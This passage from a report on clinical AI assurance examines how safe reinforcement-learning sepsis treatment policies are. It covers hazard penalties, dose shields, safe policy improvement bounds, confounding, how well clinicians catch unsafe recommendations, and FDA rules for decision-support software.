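1. Describe the system and its setting, and decide which safety requirements apply to the learned component.
2. Translate them into requirements that engineers can test.
3. Decide what data the requirements call for.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it against the requirements.
6. Test it inside the whole system.

If a stage fails, the developer returns to an earlier one. The original method suits models whose outputs can each be judged right or wrong. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapted it for policies, whose safety depends on a sequence of actions.

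An example with a simulated delivery vehicle shows why verification needs tests separate from the developers' own. The vehicle had to reach its goal in at least 60% of trips and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In the developers' 1,000 trials, it succeeded 60.2% of the time and averaged 16 steps in those zones. A separate team, whose plan the developers had not seen, then started the vehicle close to an obstacle. Success fell to 57.6%, and the time in unsafe zones rose to 23 steps. The equivalent for a sepsis policy would be to test it on patients already close to a dangerous state.

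### Four hazards in sepsis treatment

Festor and colleagues chose scenarios in which the dose of each drug would be too low or too high. They relied on the literature and on expert clinicians, who refined the definitions over several rounds. Two scenarios use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
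|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor, and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (53.7%) |
| B | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean arterial pressure 55 or below, CVP 5 mmHg or below | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D | Mean arterial pressure 75 or above, CVP 15 or above, more than 10 litres of fluid retained | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37.4%) |

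If clinicians' decisions fit a scenario defined as dangerous in more than half of the at-risk cases, either care is failing widely or the scenario describes danger poorly. Festor and colleagues found signs that the scenarios were poor descriptions. In scenario A, the untreated patients tended to have less organ failure, lower lactate and no sedation, so doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some others were probably dying patients whom the exclusion rules had missed. In scenario B, a doctor may deliberately raise blood pressure after certain kinds of brain haemorrhage.

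The limits also leave gaps. The guideline target for mean arterial pressure is 65, so a patient left untreated at 58 is well below target but doesn't count under scenario A. The paper lists other hazards it did not include, such as giving fluid quickly to patients with heart failure or fluid already in their lungs.

### What the retraining achieved

The original AI Clinician's rewards depended only on patient survival. Festor and colleagues subtracted 30 points from the reward for every decision that met one of the four descriptions of dangerous decisions, then retrained the policy.

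| | Hazardous decisions among 984,269 | Share | Change from clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | −6.6% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | −11.9% |

The clinicians' four counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the total, perhaps because some decisions met two descriptions.

The original policy, which had no penalty, already achieved more than half of the improvement over clinicians. Adding the penalty removed 1,150 hazardous recommendations, or 5.7% of those the original policy made. This was the easiest possible test of the policy, because the developers counted hazardous recommendations in the training data, using the same four descriptions they had penalised.

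The original policy made significantly fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but not in C. The statistical test treated every decision as independent, although one patient with persistently low pressure can contribute many decisions, so the p-values understate the uncertainty.

The 1.9% is also a rate per decision. If the data came from about the same 17,083 admissions as the original study, there were roughly 58 decisions per patient, and the retrained policy made an average of 1.1 hazardous recommendations per patient. Some patients probably received several and others none, but the paper doesn't give the share of patients affected. It also didn't assess whether patients fared worse after the decisions it classed as hazardous.

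Festor and colleagues conclude that the policy became safer with little loss of performance, because its estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for clinicians. These estimates can't support that conclusion. If survival still earned 100 points and death −100, as in the original study, a value of 99.5 means that almost no patients died, and a value of 0 means that about half of the clinicians' patients died. Actual mortality in the original MIMIC-III cohort was 22.5%.

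### A penalty compared with a hard constraint

With those rewards, survival is worth 200 points more than death, so a 30-point penalty counts as much as a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival, ignoring the discount. About seven hazardous decisions therefore reduce the total reward as much as one death. Festor and colleagues chose 30 by trial and error because it was necessary and sufficient to change the policy. That doesn't establish how many hazardous decisions are as bad as a death.

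For a patient with a mean arterial pressure of 52 mmHg, the algorithm might estimate 90% survival with no treatment and 72% with a low vasopressor dose, which are worth 80 and 44 points on the reward scale. A 30-point penalty for not treating lowers the first value to 50, so the policy still recommends no treatment. A 40-point penalty would reverse the choice, but a larger error in the survival estimates would reverse it back. Such errors are common when data are sparse.

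In mathematical terms, a penalty λ leads the algorithm to maximise

expected reward − λ × expected number of hazardous decisions,

while a constraint has it maximise expected reward among only those policies for which

expected number of hazardous decisions ≤ d.

A policy may not exceed the limit d, however much it improves estimated survival. But d limits only an average, so all the permitted hazards could fall on patients with heart failure. Ruling out a dangerous dose for everyone requires a constraint on each decision that removes the dose from the options whenever the patient's condition makes it hazardous.

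A hard constraint has the disadvantage of applying even when the rule is wrong. If the patient with a blood pressure of 52 normally has low blood pressure and does better without the drug, the constraint takes away that benefit. A penalty is therefore better for decisions that are usually unwise but sometimes right, with hard constraints kept for those that almost no competent doctor would defend, such as a tenfold overdose.

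Researchers now often keep the safety measure separate from the reward. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its sepsis task a safety cost based mainly on lactate, because the reward alone may not penalise dangerous states enough. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises estimated harm to individuals, which a good average outcome can hide. This penalty could cover hazards that nobody thought to list, but it discourages harm without setting a limit on it, and it depends on estimating harm correctly.

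### Dose limits at the bedside

A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and check each recommendation before anyone sees it. In this approach, which Imrie and colleagues call post-shielding, the software replaces any unsafe action with a predefined safe one. The check can use the latest blood pressure reading even if the policy uses a four-hour average.

Dose limits work best against overdoses. Software can cap the vasopressor dose at 0.65 µg/kg/min when blood pressure is above 95 mmHg, or stop fluid once a patient has retained 10 litres. Limiting the cumulative amount of fluid matters as much as limiting each dose, because several moderate doses can together overload a weak heart.

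A cap on the dose cannot prevent missing treatment, which is the hazard in scenarios A and C, and these account for 71% of the clinicians' hazardous decisions. To prevent it, the software would need a minimum dose, which is riskier than a cap because it starts a drug instead of withholding one. Alerting a doctor to check the patient is safer, but the patient's protection then depends on what the doctor does.

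### Would the remaining 1.9% pass an ALARP argument?

A manufacturer could present the 18,929 remaining recommendations as its residual risk and argue that clinicians had done worse. That comparison would help show that the risk is tolerable. But ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") also requires any further safeguards that are reasonably practicable, and several obvious ones have not been tried.

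| Further control | Scenarios it addresses | A good reason to leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Cap doses using live readings | B and D | Doctors have chosen an unusual pressure target for this patient |
| Alert staff to untreated low pressure | A and C | The bedside monitor's own alarm already does this |
| Train with a constraint or a larger penalty | All four | Tests show that it creates other hazards |
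| Give no advice for patients with unusual targets | Mainly A and B | The records don't identify them reliably |

Cost is unlikely to be a good reason for leaving out a dose cap. Suppose 10,000 patients receive an average of 1.1 hazardous recommendations each. If doctors follow one in ten, and one in a hundred of those followed is fatal, 11 people die. At HSE's value for preventing a death, preventing all 11 is worth about £25 million, far more than a dose cap is likely to cost. The manufacturer could leave the cap out only by showing that it would harm patients or achieve nothing.

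The 1.9% would therefore fail as it stands. Festor and colleagues do not offer it for clinical use, and they call their approach necessary but not sufficient. A lower percentage might pass if independent clinicians reviewed a sample of the recommendations and judged most of them appropriate for those patients. The manufacturer would still need to estimate how often the others lead to injury.

### Staying with familiar treatment when data are thin

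Lists of hazards cover only dangers that someone has foreseen. Another approach restricts the policy wherever the records contain too little evidence, whatever the dose. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced the best-known version, SPIBB, which counts how often each treatment appears in each state. If the count is below a minimum, the new policy must give that treatment in that state exactly as often as clinicians did. It can choose freely only among the other treatments.

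Suppose the minimum is 100 records, and one state appears 1,000 times:

| Vasopressor dose | Records | Estimated survival | Clinicians chose it | SPIBB policy chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Low | 370 | 83% | 37% | 97% |
| High | 30 | 93% | 3% | 3% |

An ordinary algorithm would give everyone the high dose based on data from 30 patients. SPIBB moves patients only from no dose to the low dose, leaving 3% of patients on the high dose. No hospital would choose that 3% at random, so the practical equivalent is to recommend the low dose and leave the high dose to the doctor's judgment.

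The software can also abstain, showing no advice when too few treatments meet the minimum. Those patients then receive usual care. A higher minimum makes this more frequent. The AI Clinician had an average of 263 records per state, so with a minimum of 100 records, at most two of the 25 treatments could qualify in an average state. With so few choices, the policy's recommendations would often differ little from common practice.

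Deleting rare treatments from the data is not a safe way to limit what a policy recommends. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021) tried it in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, using MIMIC-III sepsis records and a cut-off of 100. The policy trained on the remaining data had an estimated value of 11, compared with 66 for clinicians. When they kept the records and counted rare treatments as a separate objective, the estimated value was 87.

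A policy can also offer every treatment whose estimated value is close to the best, an approach found in earlier work on near-optimal "set-valued" policies that Sun and Tang cite. If four doses have estimated survival of 84%, 83%, 82% and 71%, a tolerance of 3 percentage points would let the doctor choose among the first three. This avoids false precision, but the tolerance is a risk threshold too. If a patient has 18 decisions and the doctor always picks the worst option in the set, the losses could in principle add up to 54 points. The software must also remove hazardous doses first, since a wrong estimate can make one look close to the best.

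### Choosing δ and ε

SPIBB belongs to a family of methods for *safe policy improvement*. They aim to guarantee that

V(π) ≥ V(μ) − ε, with probability at least 1 − δ,

where V(π) is the value of the new policy and V(μ) that of the behaviour policy. *Seldonian* algorithms generalise this. The user defines several kinds of unwanted behaviour, and the algorithm returns a policy only if the data give enough confidence that it avoids them all. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution.

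Satija and colleagues describe δ and ε as "the risk that the practitioner is willing to take". A small example shows why. Mortality under usual care is 20%, and a policy's estimated mortality is 18% with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. The policy passes if the upper confidence limit is no higher than 20% plus ε:

| | Upper limit | ε = 0 | ε = 1 point | ε = 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
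| δ = 10% | 19.9% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| δ = 5% | 20.5% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| δ = 1% | 21.5% | Fail | Fail | Pass |

Only the tolerance for risk changes; the policy and the data stay the same. If 10,000 patients are treated a year, an ε of 1 percentage point allows up to 100 extra deaths among them. ε serves the same purpose as a trial's non-inferiority margin. With a δ of 5%, a policy that exceeds this margin would still pass up to one time in 20.

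Both numbers apply to the average patient, so a group such as patients with heart failure needs its own requirement. Every updated version of the policy should also be compared with the original comparator, because small permitted losses could otherwise add up across updates.

The guarantee needs an enormous amount of data. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, derived one of the more economical formulas for the minimum number of records of each treatment in each state:

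n = 32V² / [ε²(1 − γ)²] × ln(8S²A² / δ),

where V is the largest possible value, γ the discount factor, S the number of states and A the number of treatments. For the AI Clinician, V is 100, γ is 0.99, S is 750 and A is 25. An increase of 2 percentage points in mortality is 4 points on its reward scale. With δ at 5%, n is about 5 billion, compared with the AI Clinician's average of 10 or 11.

These formulas cover the worst case, so the true requirement is smaller, but nobody knows by how much. In practice, developers choose the minimum count by trial. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) found that a minimum of 7 records worked best in a 25-state boating game, where a useful guarantee would have needed about 2 million. SPIBB with a low minimum still avoided the worst results much better than an unrestricted algorithm, but the developer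 can no longer claim the δ and ε of the guarantee. Scholl and colleagues also proved that Soft-SPIBB, a popular relaxation, lacks the guarantee its designers claimed. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the data requirement as substantial.

Satija and colleagues applied such limits to data from 20,954 sepsis patients, using the AI Clinician's states, doses and rewards. They required the new policy to do at least as well as clinicians on survival and to use rare treatments (those appearing fewer than 10 times in the training data) no more than clinicians did. When they optimized for survival, the policy's estimated value was 97.7 without limits and 66.1 with them, compared with 64.8 for clinicians. The limits removed nearly all of the apparent benefit, but the size of the drop partly reflects tuning, because another policy under the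 same limits reached 86.8.

The comparison of doses is easier to interpret. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor. The unrestricted policy recommended one in 562 of those states, while the two restricted policies that departed furthest from clinicians recommended one in only 93 and 134.

### How confounding breaks the guarantee

Satija and colleagues tested their methods in simulated grid worlds, where they could calculate each policy's true value. When suitably tuned, the methods broke the limits less often than the chosen maximum rate (δ) of 10%. Their guarantee doesn't account for confounding, which is present in patient records but was absent from the simulations.

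Suppose half of 10,000 patients are sturdy and half are frail, and doctors can see the difference but don't record it. The doctors give a low dose of fluid to 60% of the sturdy patients and 40% of the frail ones. The low dose raises mortality by 3 percentage points in both groups.

| | Sturdy | Frail | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received the low dose | 240 deaths in 3,000 | 760 deaths in 2,000 | 20% |
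| Received a higher dose | 100 deaths in 2,000 | 1,050 deaths in 3,000 | 23% |
| Usual care, all patients | 340 deaths in 5,000 | 1,810 deaths in 5,000 | 21.5% |
| If everyone received the low dose | 400 deaths in 5,000 | 1,900 deaths in 5,000 | 23% |

A policy of always giving the low dose has a mortality 1.5 percentage points higher than usual care, but its estimated mortality of 20% is 1.5 points lower than usual care. With this many patients, the policy passes the test even when ε is 0 and δ is 1%. SPIBB's minimum count doesn't prevent this, because both treatments have thousands of records.

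The probability 1 − δ therefore covers only sampling error. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) instead requires the new policy to do no worse than standard care across a range of possible treatment probabilities. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives a similar bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. Both methods assume a limit on the strength of confounding, the Γ of Namkoong and colleagues. In the example, Γ would have to be at least 2.25 to cover what the doctors did. A hospital using this approach therefore has to choose δ, ε and Γ.

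*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) points out that the standard guarantee also assumes the behaviour policy is known. With hospital data, an analyst can only estimate that policy.

### Formal verification

Formal verification calculates whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement, instead of testing it on a sample of cases. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied it to the ICU-Sepsis simulator, which describes patients by 716 states. Once a policy fixes the treatment in each state, only chance determines what happens next. The probability of eventually dying from state s then satisfies

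p(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) × p(s′),

where p is 1 for death and 0 for survival. COOL-MC solves these equations for all the states a policy can reach, and it can do the same for events other than death.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Survival under the best possible policy | 87.5% |
| Survival under the worst possible policy | 63.3% |
| Survival under the learned policy | 87.5% |
| Learned policy at some point gives the top fluid dose without a vasopressor | 54.1% |
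| Learned policy at some point gives the top dose of both | 10.3% |
| Patient survives without the learned policy ever giving either | 21.6% |

The learned policy matched the best possible result, but Gross found that in 93.4% of states its most influential input was the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. The policy may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That works in the simulator, where past doses and present condition are correlated, but could fail outside it.

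These probabilities are exact for the simulator, but the simulator is estimated from MIMIC-III. The worst-case survival of 63.3% would be far lower if every rarely given treatment were fatal, as Alif and colleagues assume for their lower bounds.

Gross also used a shield during training, but it replaced any treatment that was not optimal in the simulator rather than enforcing clinical dose limits. Gross suggests checking how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure, but does not report a result. Checking all four of Festor and colleagues' scenarios this way would give the proportion of simulated patients who ever receive a hazardous recommendation. The check could still miss some hazardous recommendations, because each state represents an average of many patients.

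A bedside dose limit is better suited to proof. A developer needs to analyse only the program, not how patients respond, to show that the software never displays more than 0.65 µg/kg/min when the latest pressure reading is above 95. The proof would hold for every patient whose reading is correct, including those unlike anyone in the records.

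## How much protection does a supervising clinician give?

A risk file often lists the clinician who can reject a recommendation as a risk control. In a realistic simulation of sepsis care, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations, so only about a sixth would have reached patients. But those doctors were unhurried and the unsafe doses were extreme. Other experiments suggest that clinicians miss more errors when the errors are less obvious. Doctors also reject some good recommendations, so their supervision can reduce a policy's benefit as well as its risk.

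### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. A screen then displayed recommended doses, and the doctor could revise the prescription. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine from giving the recommended doses automatically.

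The researchers invented all the recommendations. For each doctor, four were safe and two were unsafe (extreme under- or overdoses). One unsafe recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and high blood pressure.

| | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it (95% interval) | 83% (75 to 91) | 29% (21 to 37) |
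| Doctor wanted senior help after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

For a risk file, the 83% is a better figure than the 92% in the abstract, which also counts doctors who wouldn't stop the dose but asked for senior help. Counting them assumes that the senior colleague would always reject the unsafe advice. Doctors also wanted help in 40% of cases before they saw any recommendation, so a request doesn't prove that they had noticed a danger.

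Even a doctor who stops a dangerous dose may be influenced by it. After unsafe advice, doctors changed their own vasopressor prescriptions by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The 0.08 change is most of the dose the hypothetical woman with pneumonia received at hour 4.

Each doctor faced two unsafe cases, and in one of them the "nurse" made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's decision. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, decided to stop the unsafe dose but then let it go ahead. A manufacturer therefore shouldn't count a doctor and a nurse as two independent checks.

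Festor and colleagues warn that using extreme doses may have made the stopping rate too high. Other features of the experiment probably had the same effect. Doctors knew that nobody had tested the system on patients, and they committed to their own dose before seeing the advice. A third of the recommendations were unsafe, which gave them reason to stay alert. At the retrained AI Clinician's rate of 1.9%, they would see about 50 other recommendations for every hazardous one.

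The doctors in the study also had plenty of time. Those whose eye movements the researchers tracked spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each case. A 20-bed unit that received a recommendation for each patient every four hours would get 120 a day, and reviewing them at that pace would take a doctor nearly 11 hours. Doctors who already know their patients would be faster, but they would probably also check each recommendation less carefully.

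### Do explanations help?

An explanation might help a doctor see why a recommendation is wrong. The simulation displayed four kinds of explanation with every recommendation, including the measurements that had most influenced the recommendation and the predicted change in mortality. Every doctor saw these explanations, so the study can't show whether they helped doctors stop more unsafe doses.

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed where 19 of the doctors looked. Their gaze settled on the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, mostly because they looked more at the recommendation itself. The averages for the explanations were 94 and 75, but the study was too small to confirm that difference. The doctors didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more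 often after unsafe advice.

An earlier experiment did compare advice with and without an explanation. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe on a computer for patients from MIMIC-III. In some cases the doctors saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw earlier doctors' prescriptions, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those doses with a list of the five measurements that contributed most to the recommendation.

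The AI Clinician's doses shifted prescriptions by an average of 90 mL of fluid an hour without an explanation and 85 mL with one. The average vasopressor shift was 0.05 µg/kg/min in both cases. Doctors who called the explanations useful didn't follow the explained advice more closely than other doctors did, so a manufacturer can't use a satisfaction survey to determine whether explanations affect prescribing. The experiment measured how much the advice influenced doctors, but not how well they caught errors, because it didn't classify the advice as safe or unsafe.

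### Errors that are harder to see

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 American critical-care physicians on written cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. The researchers' software recommends the treatment that had the lowest death rate among similar patients in MIMIC-IV. In a retrospective evaluation, it appeared better than clinicians overall, but the advantage disappeared in several kinds of complex case. The researchers deliberately used complex cases for the experiment, and five specialists rated every possible treatment beforehand.

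| What the physicians saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Would have done so by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. Their advantage over physicians without advice could be due to chance (p = 0.077), so the experiment is stronger evidence that physicians can compensate for poor advice than that the advice helps them.

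Doctors chose exactly the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. But when it was poor, many chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the fluid and changing the vasopressor. A hospital that records only whether doctors accepted or rejected each recommendation would miss these adjustments.

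The warnings about treatments to avoid sometimes did harm. When the advice was poor, physicians chose the treatments it warned against 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without the warning. An incorrect bedside alert could likewise discourage a good treatment.

Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, found a much higher rate of missed errors. The 59 nurses and 9 physicians in the study accepted 374 of 748 incorrect recommendations (50%), even though they reported trusting these less, and rejected 16.5% of the correct ones. The cases were fictional primary-care patients and most participants were nurses, so 50% is a pessimistic figure for intensive-care doctors. Training doesn't remove the problem. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour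 course on AI, but those who received flawed advice from ChatGPT still did significantly worse at diagnosis.

### From recommendations to patients

The share of decisions in which a hazardous recommendation reaches a patient is

hazardous recommendations × share that clinicians miss.

If the retrained AI Clinician makes a hazardous recommendation in 1.9% of decisions, and doctors miss 17% of these, as they did with unsafe doses in the simulation, then a hazardous recommendation gets through in about 0.3% of decisions (0.019 × 0.17). At an average of 1.1 hazardous recommendations per patient, there would be 11,000 among 10,000 patients, and doctors would let 1,870 through. If one in a hundred of those were fatal, about 19 patients would die. If doctors missed half of the hazardous recommendations, 5,500 would get through and 55 patients would die.

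A single miss rate also hides differences between hazards. Most clinicians would consider the simulation's unsafe doses inappropriate. But in the records used to retrain the AI Clinician, clinicians left dangerously low blood pressure untreated in about 54% of the cases at risk. A doctor who would have withheld treatment anyway has no reason to reject a recommendation to withhold it.

Suppose doctors miss 54% of the recommendations that leave low blood pressure untreated and 17% of the other hazardous ones. If untreated low pressure makes up 71% of the hazards, as it did among the clinicians' own decisions, doctors miss 43% overall, and about 4,760 hazardous recommendations get through. Some of these would be appropriate for the patient, because the definitions of a hazard are imperfect. Others would add no risk beyond that of usual care, because the doctor would have made the same mistake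 alone. They still matter to a manufacturer that claims the doctor as a safeguard, because the doctor doesn't stop them.

### If misses rise with trust

Doctors may check a policy less if it is usually right. The table shows what could happen if the manufacturer halves the number of hazardous recommendations, but doctors then miss half of those that remain instead of 17%.

| | Hazardous recommendations per 10,000 patients | Share missed | Reach patients |
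|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, doctors alert | 11,000 | 17% | 1,870 |
| Original policy, doctors trusting | 11,000 | 50% | 5,500 |
| Improved policy, doctors alert | 5,500 | 17% | 935 |
| Improved policy, doctors trusting | 5,500 | 50% | 2,750 |

If doctors become this trusting, the improved policy exposes more patients to hazards than the original did. The improvement disappears once the miss rate doubles to 34%.

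The best-known evidence for such an effect comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. This is strong evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary information. But there was no comparison group without the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show how much the initial trust contributed.

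Doctors' stated trust in AI is a poor guide to their behaviour. In the prescribing experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how closely they followed its doses. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that perceived reliability did not predict physicians' reliance on AI either. They asked 105 physicians whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI system had labelled as highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians saw each outcome immediately, but still treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. They also judged the drug more effective in the first group.

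In a second experiment, 118 physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for one group and 47 for the other, although it had no effect in either. Deferring to the labels was partly reasonable, since the disease was invented and the physicians had no other information about the patients. But the results cast doubt on the idea that staff will learn from experience when a policy's advice is wrong, especially in sepsis, where outcomes are much harder to interpret.

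Clinicians can also lose trust in a system that is performing as well as expected. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found studies in which this happened after clinicians saw the system make errors. The miss rate a manufacturer measures before launch may therefore be too high or too low a year later.

A hospital could track how often staff miss errors by giving them simulated cases with deliberately wrong advice, which *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) recommends for training. If staff missed 17 of 100, the true miss rate would probably be between 10% and 25%. The review also recommends that clinicians assess the patient before seeing the advice. The doctors in the simulation did this, so a hospital that displays the recommendation first can't assume it will match their 83%.

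Software can also show clinicians which advice to check more carefully. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Three of the six ChatGPT recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the scores of three other language models. That group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). A sepsis version would need a second source of advice that makes different errors, but a second policy trained on the same hospital records would probably share many of the first policy's mistakes.

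### A better idea or a dangerous one?

A policy can improve on usual care only if it sometimes disagrees with clinicians. This creates what Festor and colleagues call a "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which the system's advice improves outcomes on average but is occasionally poor, and doctors don't get the context they need to tell when. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, a 2026 study of sepsis decisions, similarly points out that some treatments are better than others, but a clinician can't necessarily know which at the time.

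Suppose a policy's surprising recommendations for 10,000 patients would prevent 130 deaths and cause 30 if doctors followed them all.

| How doctors respond to surprising advice | Deaths prevented | Deaths caused | Net deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow all of it | 130 | 30 | 100 |
| Reject all of it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Follow half, unable to tell good from bad | 65 | 15 | 50 |
| Follow 71% of the good and 17% of the bad | 92 | 5 | 87 |

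The last row uses the simulation's rates for safe and unsafe advice. Supervision prevents 25 of the 30 deaths the policy would cause, but it also loses 38 of the 130 lives the policy would save. If doctors follow 17% of the bad advice, they must follow at least 81% of the good advice for supervision to save more lives than it loses. They would probably follow less than the 71% seen in the simulation, because the simulation's safe recommendations were not chosen to be surprising.

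None of the sepsis experiments measured how often doctors accept a surprising but better recommendation. Festor and colleagues designed their unsafe doses to seem inappropriate to most clinicians, and Sivaraman and colleagues used specialists' ratings to define the best treatments. Both methods could classify an unconventional dose as wrong, and count its rejection as a success, even if it would have saved the patient.

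Asking doctors to be more sceptical would stop more dangerous advice but also more good advice. In the simulation, they already stopped 29% of safe recommendations. If 1.9% of recommendations were hazardous, they would stop about 18 safe ones for every hazardous one they stopped. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, list excessive reliance on software and excessive aversion to it as separate hazards, and argue that ISO 14971 does not fully capture such risks. A manufacturer that claims supervision as a control should therefore report both how much unsafe advice clinicians stop and how much good advice they reject.

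Doctors protect best against advice that would be wrong for almost any patient. They are much less likely to catch a policy like policy D, whose doses were all slightly too low. A randomised trial that found a benefit would give doctors a reason to accept unfamiliar advice.

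## What do regulators require, and does any of them state a number?

Device laws in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom require a manufacturer to show that a product's benefits outweigh its risks, but neither the laws nor the regulators set a maximum residual risk for a treatment policy. In the United States, a reviewer weighs the evidence for each product. In the EU, the manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and an independent body checks them. A risk matrix used in England's National Health Service (NHS) comes closest to a general scale, but it defines its levels in words.

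### When a treatment recommender is a device in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software as a device only if it meets the legal definition of one. Congress narrowed that definition in December 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current interpretation. Software for clinicians falls outside the definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

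1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as test results or guidelines.
3. It supports the clinician's decision with recommendations and does not direct it.
4. It lets the clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

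Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the document, includes examples on both sides of the line:

| Software | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts staff to possible sepsis | Device | Specific and time-critical |
| Looks for deterioration in hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings | Device | Analyses a pattern; time-critical |
| Advises whether to start a drug for suspected stroke | Device | Specific and time-critical |
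| Offers several intravenous fluids based on daily blood tests | Not a device, if staff can review the basis | Gives options, not a directive |
| Recommends one antibiotic from symptoms and history | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Only one option is appropriate |

A sepsis dosing policy would probably fail the first criterion. FDA treats a single blood pressure reading as medical information and repeated readings as a pattern, though it acknowledges a continuum between them. A developer might avoid the problem by using only the latest reading, but then the policy could not take the trend into account.

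The policy would also fail the third criterion if it recommended a single dose, because that counts as a directive. Since January 2026, FDA has not intended to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The manufacturer of a sepsis policy could hardly rely on this exception, because the Surviving Sepsis Campaign accepts both liberal and restrictive fluid strategies after the initial dose. Listing several acceptable doses would satisfy the third criterion but not the others.

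Time is the largest obstacle to meeting FDA's fourth criterion. FDA considers a clinician making an urgent decision unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, so software for such decisions fails the criterion. At a public briefing in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials linked this to automation bias, which they said increases when staff have to act quickly.

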